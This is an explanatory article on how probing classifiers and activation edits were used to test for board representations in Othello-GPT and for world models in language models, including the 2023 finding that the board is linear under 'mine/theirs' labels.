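# Probe evidence for world models in Othello-GPT and large language models, and how it was revised

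## What probes measure and why they entered the world-model debate

A world model is a neural network's internal representation of the state or structure of whatever its data describe. In a network trained only on lists of game moves, for example, it could be a representation of the position on the board. Researchers look for world models with probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained to predict a property of the world from the numbers inside a network. Two such findings became well known. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used a probe to recover the board from Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. A year later, other researchers recovered the locations and dates of real places, people and events from large language models. Later work revised both claims by showing that the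 board had a simpler encoding than the first probes suggested and that much of the information about locations and dates could be recovered from word statistics.

### The question before 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or, in a game transcript, a move. Training adjusts the network only to improve that prediction, so the dispute was over what a network has to contain to predict well. It might store surface statistics, which are regularities among the tokens themselves, such as which words tend to occur together. Or it might represent the process that produced the text and derive its predictions from that. The difference matters in practice because a correlation that holds in the training data may fail on other kinds of data.

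Some sceptics thought the answer followed from the training method. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. By "meaning" they meant the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the sceptics the slogan "stochastic parrot" for a language model that stitches together forms from its training data without reference to what they mean. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical version of the sceptical argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They proved that in some cases no algorithm can use assertions, passages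 of text that give indirect clues to meaning, to reproduce relations such as equivalence between expressions.

These arguments don't settle what a particular network contains. A network could track every piece in a chess game without representing anyone's communicative intentions, so it could have a world model even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning. Training on strings also doesn't limit a network to string statistics. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls the inference that it does a strawman, arguing that neural sequence architectures can in principle implement rich generative systems. Whether a given network does so is an empirical question that requires looking inside it.

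### From a sequence to activations

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, might be given the text "The chest holds only a key. You take the key. The chest is". It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table learned in training. Othello-GPT uses 512 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result at each position.

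Each step computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at a given position is a running sum that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. In the example, "empty" should get a high probability.

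The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The word "empty" does not appear in the text, but by some middle layer the vector at the final "is" may combine information from "key", "take" and "chest". If the state of the chest can be read from that vector, the network may have computed it.

### Training and scoring a probe

To test for this, a researcher writes or generates several thousand such texts and runs them through the network without changing its weights. For each text, they save the vector *h* at the final position after a chosen layer and label it with the true state of the chest. They train the probe on most of these pairs and score it on the rest, the held-out data, because a flexible enough classifier can fit almost any examples it was trained on.

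A linear probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*). It gives each possible answer a weighted sum of the activations *h* plus a constant, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. The usual nonlinear probe has two layers and computes softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This extra step lets it detect some properties that a linear probe misses even though the information is fully present in the activations. Suppose two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, are each either +1 or −1, and the property holds when their signs agree. No weighted sum with a cut-off sorts more than three of the four combinations correctly. A two-layer probe can compute ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂) + ReLU(−*h*₁ − *h*₂), which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ.

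When a property has distinct classes, researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy, the share of held-out cases it gets right, or by its error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy. Both scores need to be compared with a baseline. In one experiment described below, a probe labelled names of people, places and organisations with 93.5% accuracy, but always giving the most common label scores 86.1%.

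For a quantity such as a latitude or a year the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

If the true values are 0, 10 and 20 and the probe predicts 2, 10 and 18, the squared errors sum to 8 and the squared deviations from the average sum to 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. Always predicting the average, 10, gives an R² of 0. Predicting the values in reverse order gives −3, because R² is negative when a probe does worse than always predicting the average.

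Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, built a working definition on this procedure. Write *w* for the state of the world, α for the process that turns it into data, *f*₁ for the network's computation up to some layer, and *g* for the probe. The activations contain a world model if

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

at least approximately, where φ(*w*) is a simplified description of the world, and both *g* and φ belong to some class of simple functions fixed in advance. In the example *w* is the room, α(*w*) the text, and φ(*w*) the fact that the chest is empty. The definition asks only for the current state, with no ability to simulate what an action would do. Stricter versions are in dispute.

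### How a good score can mislead

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe could get these tags right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

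| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task but differ on the random tags. The large nonlinear probe could memorise nearly the whole arbitrary list, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is better, but it still scores 71.2% on the random tags. Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy.

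Belinkov (2021) discusses the limits of control tasks in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. The same may be true for a property of a board position. There is also a case for powerful probes, since the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. A simple probe is better for learning which information is easy to read off.

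Another comparison replaces the trained network with a copy that has random weights. Probes on these copies often score well even though the copies have learned nothing, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. This is unsurprising in a game like Othello, where the list of moves determines the position, so the input already contains all the information a network could have about it. Training can put that information into a form that a simple probe can read, and the margin over the random copy gives an idea of how far it has done so. Other studies compare against the most common label, or against static word embeddings, which assign each word the same vector in every context. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned such comparisons into a general scale, which runs from what simple features of the input already predict to what the full input can predict.

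A probe that passes these checks may still be decoding information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner, in the second part of their introduction, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent that word.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can find information a network did not need for its training task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the same architecture was trained on an equal number of unrestricted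 pairs, the probe reached 82.9%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same architecture started from random vectors instead, in a run on the full training data, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

### What an intervention adds

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by changing its activations while it runs and observing the effect on its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed from the activations the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

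Deleting coarse part-of-speech information from BERT's final layer cut its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas deleting an equal number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries, so a deletion that does no damage shows only that the model doesn't use the information after that point.

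Editing is a more demanding test than deletion. The researcher changes the activations to encode a different state, such as a full chest instead of an empty one, and then runs the remaining layers. If the network uses the state of the chest, its output should now fit a full chest. Deletion can hurt a network's performance for many reasons, so researchers need to delete random directions as a control. With an edit, the researcher predicts what the new output should be, and random damage would seldom produce that output.

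A failed edit is harder to interpret. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, several layers may read and write the same information in the residual stream, so an effective edit may have to change more than one layer.

### Chess moves and beakers

Two studies from 2021 led fairly directly to the Othello work. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 chess games. Their notation gives only the start and end square of each move, so "f1b5" moves whatever piece is on f1 to b5. This let them test the network without training a probe. They gave it the beginning of a game that was not in its training data, added "f1", and checked whether the next token it predicted was a legal destination. To predict legal destinations, the network needs to represent, in some form, which piece is on f1 and what blocks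 its path.

The top prediction was legal in 97.7% of cases when the prompt named the piece that moved next in the real game, and in 91.9% when it named another movable piece. With 15,000 training games, the first figure was only 74.0%. In a variant, the researchers added piece letters to a random 15% of the training moves so that they could prompt with "N" and get back the square of a knight. These prompts produced a correct square at least 99.6% of the time. The design's advantage is that it has no probe that could memorise anything, but outputs alone don't show how the network tracks the pieces internally. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) continues the use of chess for this purpose by training networks to output the complete game state after every move.

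Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, did look inside, and offered their results as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. They took BART and T5, two models pretrained on ordinary text, and trained them further on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. A linear probe then had to recover each beaker's final contents from the vectors at the words that had stated its initial contents. (These models encode a whole text at once, so later instructions can affect the vectors of earlier words.)

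The probe was right about 75.5% of beakers on T5, compared with 64.9% on a random network and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. The evidence is therefore a margin of about ten points over the random network. In a second domain, a text adventure with rooms and containers, the probe was right about 96.9% of objects, compared with 81.8% for always guessing the most common state. It recovered every fact about a situation in only 53.8% of cases, but the figure for the random network was 11.3%.

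Their intervention is the more persuasive part. They wrote two versions of a text, one that emptied the first beaker and one that emptied the second. They then replaced the second beaker's vectors in the first text's activations with those from the second text. No actual text had produced this mixture, which should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmixed versions. BART showed the same pattern at a lower level, with 57.7% for the mixture. The situations involved only a few objects, and Li, Nye and Andreas left open whether the models' mistakes came from errors in the represented state.

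Li, Hopkins and colleagues combined the two approaches, using a game whose state is known exactly after every move along with trained probes and edits to the activations. They chose Othello because it has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

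## 2022: A nonlinear probe reads the board from Othello-GPT

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every disc trapped this way flips to the player's colour. A player who cannot flip anything must pass. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

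The sample opening in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* shows how flipping works. Black plays C4, which traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E4, so D4 turns black. White replies with C3, which traps D4 diagonally against the white disc on E5, so D4 turns white again. If White had played C5 instead, D5 would have flipped and D4 would have stayed black. The colour of D4 therefore depends on two moves to other squares. D4 itself never appears in a transcript, because the square is full from the start.

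A list of moves makes it easy to tell which squares are occupied, since each move names the square it fills. Colour is harder to work out because later moves can flip a disc. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) report in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* that an average move flips 2.2 discs in games with random legal moves. Some of those discs may be several squares away from the move. They also tried two variants of the game without flipping, in which a linear probe could recover the board almost perfectly from the raw move list instead of a network's activations.

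A programmer would handle flips by keeping a board and updating it after every move. The interpretability researcher Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a transformer can't do this, because it has a fixed number of layers and has to work out the board for every point in the game in parallel.

### The network and its training games

Othello-GPT is a small GPT-style transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads and 512 numbers for each position in the sequence. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), one of the later studies that use it, gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. The model treats a game as a sentence and each move as a word. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. All the weights, including the token vectors, start out random, so the network begins with no information that C3 and C4 are neighbours,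 or that there is a board or a second player. Attention is restricted to earlier moves, so the activations at a given move can reflect only the game up to that point.

Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Othello-GPT on two kinds of games. The championship dataset combined 7,605 games between human experts from one online archive with 132,921 from another. They used 80% of the combined games for training. The synthetic dataset had 20 million games for training and about 3.8 million for validation, all made of random legal moves.

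The paper describes the synthetic games as a uniform sample of the endpoints of the game tree, but Nanda and Brodjian and colleagues say each move was chosen uniformly from the legal moves. If they are right, the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability, so the network has no strategy to learn and only has to work out which moves are legal. A network trained on expert games has a more complicated target, because experts avoid many legal moves.

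The researchers gave each network the beginnings of games it had not seen and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model, and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

A network could get a good score by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the game tree by training another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C4, one of Black's four possible first moves. This network still had an error rate of 0.02%. Even if only a quarter of the test games opened with C4 and every error fell in those games, the error rate there would be about 0.08%.

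This rules out the possibility that the network looks up complete games from its training data. The network could still have memorized boards, because different move orders can lead to the same position. For example, the sequences C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 produce identical boards, so the position could appear many times in the training data even if the first sequence never does. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that boards probably recur across the test games. They argue that memorizing boards instead of move sequences would support their hypothesis, since the network would first have to identify the board. The test also doesn't rule out that the network relies on shorter patterns, such as rules about a few recent moves in one corner of the board.

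### Reading the board

To look for a board inside the network, the researchers recorded each layer's output activations at the latest move and paired them with the true board position. For each layer, they trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. They trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The nonlinear probes were two-layer networks. The researchers also trained both linear and nonlinear probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights.

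The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
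| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The best linear probe on the synthetic model gets 20.4% of squares wrong, or about 13 out of 64, which is only about seven points better than the same probe on a random network. The best nonlinear probe gets 1.7% wrong, about one square per board, compared with 26.2% on the random network at the same layer. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.10 points, so chance does not explain the gap.

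The paper gives the simplest baseline, calling every square empty, an error rate of 52.95% in the main text and 47% in a footnote. The two numbers add up to about 100%, so one of them must be an accuracy, and counting squares suggests that it is the footnote's. After *t* moves, 60 − *t* squares are empty, so an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty over the first 59 moves of a full game. Calling every square empty is then right about 47% of the time and wrong about 53%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a stronger baseline that picks the most common state of each square at each point in the game and is wrong 38.2% of the time.

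The probes on the random network beat both baselines. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned disc colours at random would get half of the occupied squares wrong, or about 26.5% of all squares. The random network's score is close to that. By this reckoning, the linear probe on the trained network recovers little information about colour. Garg later found that such a probe does worse than placing the discs in order and never flipping any of them.

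The nonlinear probes' error on the synthetic model falls steadily from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rises to 4.6% after the last. This pattern fits a network that builds up the board over several layers. If the probes were working out the position from a stored copy of the move list, there would be no obvious reason for their error to fall so much in later layers. The error on the championship model never falls below 9.4%, and later behavioural tests revealed further weaknesses in that model.

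In an appendix, Li and colleagues compared probe accuracy by how long each square had been in its current state. Probes with a moderate number of hidden units did best on squares that had changed neither very recently nor very long ago. They think this is because the network takes some time to register a change and later loses some of the information.

### Could the probe be doing the work?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was not impressed by the probe result at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that the activations might be only a compressed list of moves. A powerful enough nonlinear probe could decode the list and compute the board from it, in which case the 98% accuracy would be due to the probe. The same worry led Hewitt and Liang to test probes on random tags.

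Results from the random network partly answer her. Its activations also contain information about the moves, but the same kind of probe, trained the same way, still gets about a quarter of the squares wrong. The nonlinear probe can't work out an Othello board from an arbitrary scrambling of the transcript, so training Othello-GPT must have made the probe's task much easier.

However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the computation the probe does. A two-layer probe could be accurate because the network stores the colours in a complicated form, or because it stores a few simpler facts from which the probe can compute the colours in one more step. Nanda thought the second explanation likelier when he read the paper, because he expected networks to store the features they use as directions in activation space, where a linear probe can find them.

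Li and colleagues also examined the probes' weights, which give one vector for each square. They projected the 64 vectors into three dimensions and connected neighbouring squares. For the trained network, the result resembles the board's grid, and Kenneth Li compares its shape to a cloth draped over a ball in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). For the random network, the grid is jumbled, though some order remains. The researchers suggest that the shape may come from correlations between neighbouring squares. If so, it is weak evidence that the network represents the board, because the probes could have learned those correlations from their training labels, which came from real boards.

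### Changing a disc inside the network

The intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. For example, after Black's opening move C4, White can legally play C3, E3 or C5. If D4 were white instead of black, C3 would become illegal, E3 and C5 would stay legal, and B4, F4 and D6 would become legal. If the network predicts moves from its representation of the board, changing D4 in that representation should change its predictions in the same way.

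The edit uses the probe in reverse. Training a probe keeps the activations fixed and adjusts the probe's weights until its answers match the board. Here the weights stay fixed and the researchers adjust the activations *x* at the latest move until the probe reports the desired board *B*′:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output and *L* is its cross-entropy loss, which is high when the probe gives the desired state a low probability. The derivative measures how the loss changes with each of the 512 numbers, and α sets the size of the step. Repeating the step performs gradient descent on the network's activations instead of its weights.

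One such edit is usually not enough, because later layers can still use the unedited activations at earlier moves, and these can push the square back towards its original colour. The researchers therefore edit the activations after a chosen starting layer and again after each later layer. The starting layer matters because the early layers do not yet represent the board reliably enough to edit. If the edits start too late, the probe's output matches the new board, but too few layers remain to compute the legal moves.

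The method could also change other squares, since one vector encodes the whole board. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes to the other 63 squares. It made no consistent difference, and some penalty strengths gave worse results than no penalty.

To score an edit, they counted a move as predicted if its probability was above 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board. In the example *N* is 5, so a move needs a probability above 10%, and a perfectly edited network would give each legal move 20%. Each illegal move predicted counts as one error, as does each legal move missed. If the edit had no effect, the network would still predict C3, E3 and C5. It would score four errors, one for predicting C3 and three for missing B4, F4 and D6.

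Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases from an ordinary benchmark and another 1,000 with boards that no legal game can reach. The example above is one of the unreachable boards, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white, but the edited board has three black and two white. If the network's internal state only summarized the move sequence, and the probe projected a board onto that summary, there would be no reason to expect the right predictions for a board that no legal sequence of moves produces.

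The error counts differ between versions of the paper. In one, the best edits start at layer 5 and reduce the average from 2.23 errors to 0.22 on the ordinary benchmark, and from 1.76 to 0.18 on unreachable boards. In the other, they start at layer 4 and the averages fall from 2.68 to 0.12 and from 2.59 to 0.06. Both Nanda et al. and The Gradient give 0.12 for the ordinary benchmark. In either version, the edits remove about 90% or more of the errors, and they work as well on unreachable boards as on ordinary ones. Edits based on linear probes left more errors than no edit.

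The two benchmarks may differ less than they appear to. Brodjian and colleagues note that in the original code a flipped board need not be reachable by any legal game, so the ordinary benchmark may also contain impossible boards. This does not weaken the result, because impossible boards are the harder test.

Nanda considers the result very strong evidence that the network uses what the probe found, although he says he is immediately sceptical of such a complicated technique, since gradient descent could easily push a network far from its normal functioning. It might also force the output it was supposed to test, but the edit specifies only the colour of a square, not which moves should become legal. The remaining layers have to compute the legal moves from the altered activations.

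The result has also held up in new networks. In 2026, Brodjian and colleagues trained their own transformers of the same size and used a similar gradient method to flip single discs after 20 moves. They scored the predictions for the affected squares from −1 (matching the original board) to +1 (matching the edited board). The edits moved the average from −0.93 to +0.83 and worked on both reachable and unreachable boards. Their probes labelled the discs relative to the player to move, so this is a test of the method rather than an exact replication.

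### Latent saliency maps

The same edits can show which squares a prediction depends on. To explain why the network predicts C3 as a legal move in the example, a researcher records the probability it gives to C3, flips one disc in the activations, runs the rest of the network, and subtracts the new probability from the old one. Doing this for every occupied square and colouring the board by the differences gives what Li and colleagues call a latent saliency map, where "latent" refers to the network's internal activations. The map shows which discs on the board mattered to the prediction, whereas an ordinary saliency map would show which moves in the transcript did.

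For the synthetic model, the maps mostly highlight the discs that make a move legal, which are the opposing discs in the line and the player's own disc at the far end. An Othello player could guess from these maps that the network had learned the rules. The maps for the championship model also highlight many discs that don't affect whether a move is legal. Li and colleagues think this makes sense for a network trained to imitate experts, whose moves depend on the whole position.

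Because the maps show the effect of changing one disc at a time, they can miss discs that a human would count as part of the explanation for a prediction. If a move traps two opposing discs in a row, flipping the one further from the move still leaves the nearer one trapped, so the move stays legal and the further disc gets a low score. Similarly, a move that captures discs along two lines stays legal if only one line is broken.

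### What the paper concluded

Li and colleagues concluded that their experiments provide evidence that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board and uses it to produce moves. They also concluded that this representation can be causally linked to the model's predictions and that it appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way."

The first two rest mainly on the interventions, with the comparison between trained and random networks as support. They concern a network trained on one game with simple rules and a fully known state, and Li and colleagues left open whether anything similar happens in models trained on natural language. They also don't require that the network choose moves only by using the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the original researchers, wrote in 2025 that the network also uses a variety of brittle heuristics.

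The claim about nonlinearity depends on narrower evidence, the gap between 20.4% error for the best linear probe and 1.7% for the best nonlinear one. The failure of edits based on linear probes also supported the claim, but it was not an independent check because the edits used the same probes. All of these probes labeled discs as black or white. A linear probe's failure at this task shows that the network has no simple direction for "black" on a given square, but it might still have one for another description of the same disc. Within months, Nanda found a direction for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move.

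## 2023: The board is linear once squares are labelled mine or theirs

In 2023 Nanda took Li and colleagues' trained Othello-GPT and changed only the labels the probe had to predict. The probe now classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe recovered the board almost perfectly. Nanda did the core of the work in about 20 hours over two and a half days, and followed it in September with a systematic study with colleagues.

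### How the new label came up

Nanda got the idea for these labels while tracing which neurons contributed to particular moves, when he noticed that some were active on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 was active on Black's turns when one square held a white disc and the next square on the diagonal held a black one, and on White's turns when the colours were reversed. Both cases fit a single rule if discs are labelled relative to the player to move: an opposing disc, then one of the player's own. The neuron also seems to require an empty square just before the opposing disc, and these three conditions together make a move to that square legal.

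The rules of Othello treat both players alike, so if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same squares would be legal moves. A network can therefore use the same computations to predict both players' moves if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's.

Nanda checked the idea by training one probe only on positions with Black to play and another only on positions with White to play, both with the old black and white labels. Each was nearly perfect in the middle of the game. He left out the first and last five moves, where the activations looked unusual, so his task was a little easier than the original one. The two probes learned almost exactly opposite directions. The Black-to-play probe also worked on White's turns once he swapped its two colours, though less well in the corners.

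According to Nanda, researchers disagreed before his result about whether the representation was linear. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the 2022 probe was doing a computation on top of linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original researchers, thought the network's representation was itself nonlinear.

### Why a linear probe fails on black and white

Let *r* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *s* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's absolute colour *c*, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then *r* × *s*.

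| Player to move | Disc's owner | *r* | *s* | *c* = *r* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

If the activations hold *r* and *s* as two separate directions, a linear probe can compute any sum *ar* + *bs* + *d* and label the disc black when the sum is positive. In the two black cases the sums are *a* + *b* + *d* and −*a* − *b* + *d*, which add up to 2*d*. In the two white cases they are −*a* + *b* + *d* and *a* − *b* + *d*, which also add up to 2*d*. To get all four cases right, 2*d* would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

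Some values of *a*, *b* and *d* get three of the four cases right, but training doesn't lead to them. When all four cases are equally common, the probe's loss is lowest at *a* = *b* = *d* = 0, where it gives every disc even odds of being black or white. A linear probe can still learn whether a square is empty, because that doesn't depend on whose turn it is. This explains why the linear probes with black and white labels did little better than finding the empty squares and guessing the colours.

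A two-layer probe can compute the product, since two hidden units per square are enough to detect whether *r* and *s* have the same sign. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe of 2022 had learned something like this. The turn is easy to find from whether the move number is odd or even, as long as nobody has passed.

Training a probe on only every other move keeps *s* constant. The colour is then *r* on Black's turns and −*r* on White's, so a linear probe can recover it. This is why Nanda's two probes worked and were negatives of each other. Training one probe on all the moves mixes these two opposite relationships, which cancel out.

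### Accuracy by layer

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes with the new labels on each layer and tested them on 1,000 new games. They give these accuracies, in percent, for eight successive points in the network:

| Point | Linear, random weights | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
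| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

At its best, the linear probe with the new labels gets 99.6% of squares right, which means about one wrong square in every four boards. The nonlinear probe with the old labels peaks at 98.7%.

The last column probably doesn't line up with the others. At point 0, the black/white probes do about as well as always guessing a square's most common state at that stage of the game, which is right 61.8% of the time. Such low accuracy is plausible if point 0 comes before the first layer, when the vector holds only the latest move. But then the last column's 90.9% would be far too high, because Nanda and colleagues report that before the first attention step, their probe tells empty squares from occupied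 ones with only 76.8% accuracy.

The most likely explanation is that the last column starts one layer later. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports almost the same sequence for a separately trained eight-layer network, with 90.8%, 94.8% and 97.1% after its first three layers. Even with the last column moved down a row, the linear probe with the new labels still beats the nonlinear one by 0.7 to 2.3 points at every layer they share.

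The gap between 99.6% and 34.5% greatly overstates what training added, because the random-weights baseline is so low. The figures in that column, 34% to 37%, are about what random guessing among three labels would give and worse than calling every square empty. In 2022 a linear probe on an untrained copy of the network got 71% to 73% of squares right, but the two baselines are not comparable. The 2023 probe formula has no constant term, which may be part of the reason its baseline is lower. Garg's later work on how much the move list reveals under each labelling is a better guide to what training added.

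### Editing the board by adding one vector

If the network represents "mine" and "theirs" as directions, shifting the activations along one of them should be enough to change a disc. Nanda first took the activations after layer 4, measured how far they pointed in the mine-versus-theirs direction for one square, and reversed the sign of that component. This worked on the first cases he tried, but he had to adjust the strength by hand, and flipping two discs at once was less reliable. The edits were also incomplete. In one of his examples, a newly legal move rose from a log probability of −11 to −4, or from about 0.002% to 2%, while an ordinary legal move has about 14%. He considered this the weakest part of the project.

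Nanda and colleagues then tested a simpler edit systematically. At each layer they replaced the activations *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*

where *p* is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square and α sets the strength. The gradient method of 2022 searched for a new set of activations in every case. Here the direction is the same for every game.

They compared the network's *N* most probable moves with the *N* legal moves on the edited board and counted both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The average number of errors over 1,000 cases was:

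| Edit | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient method with nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding one vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Both lists have *N* moves, so each illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 means about 50 such mistakes in 1,000 cases. The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to matter, especially as the 2022 researchers described a slightly different scoring rule. The important result is that a much simpler method works equally well. Using one fixed vector per square also leaves much less room than gradient descent for pushing the network far from its normal functioning.

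The erasures are a further test because a played square never becomes empty again in Othello, so the network had no such games in its training data. Its predictions still almost always fitted the altered board.

Nanda and colleagues found that the edits worked only when applied at enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written by earlier ones, or that the network may partly undo the change. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also achieved nearly perfect edits.

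### From the move list to the board

A linear probe also helps trace where information comes from. Because the residual stream is a running sum of the components' outputs, the probe's output splits into one contribution per component, which isn't true of a nonlinear probe.

Nanda and colleagues used the probe to explain how the network finds empty squares. The network only needs to know which moves have been played, and attention heads in the first layer copy this information from earlier positions. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers compared a head's output when that square has been played with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions, so "empty" is close to "not played". The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rises from 76.8% to 98.9% after the first attention step.

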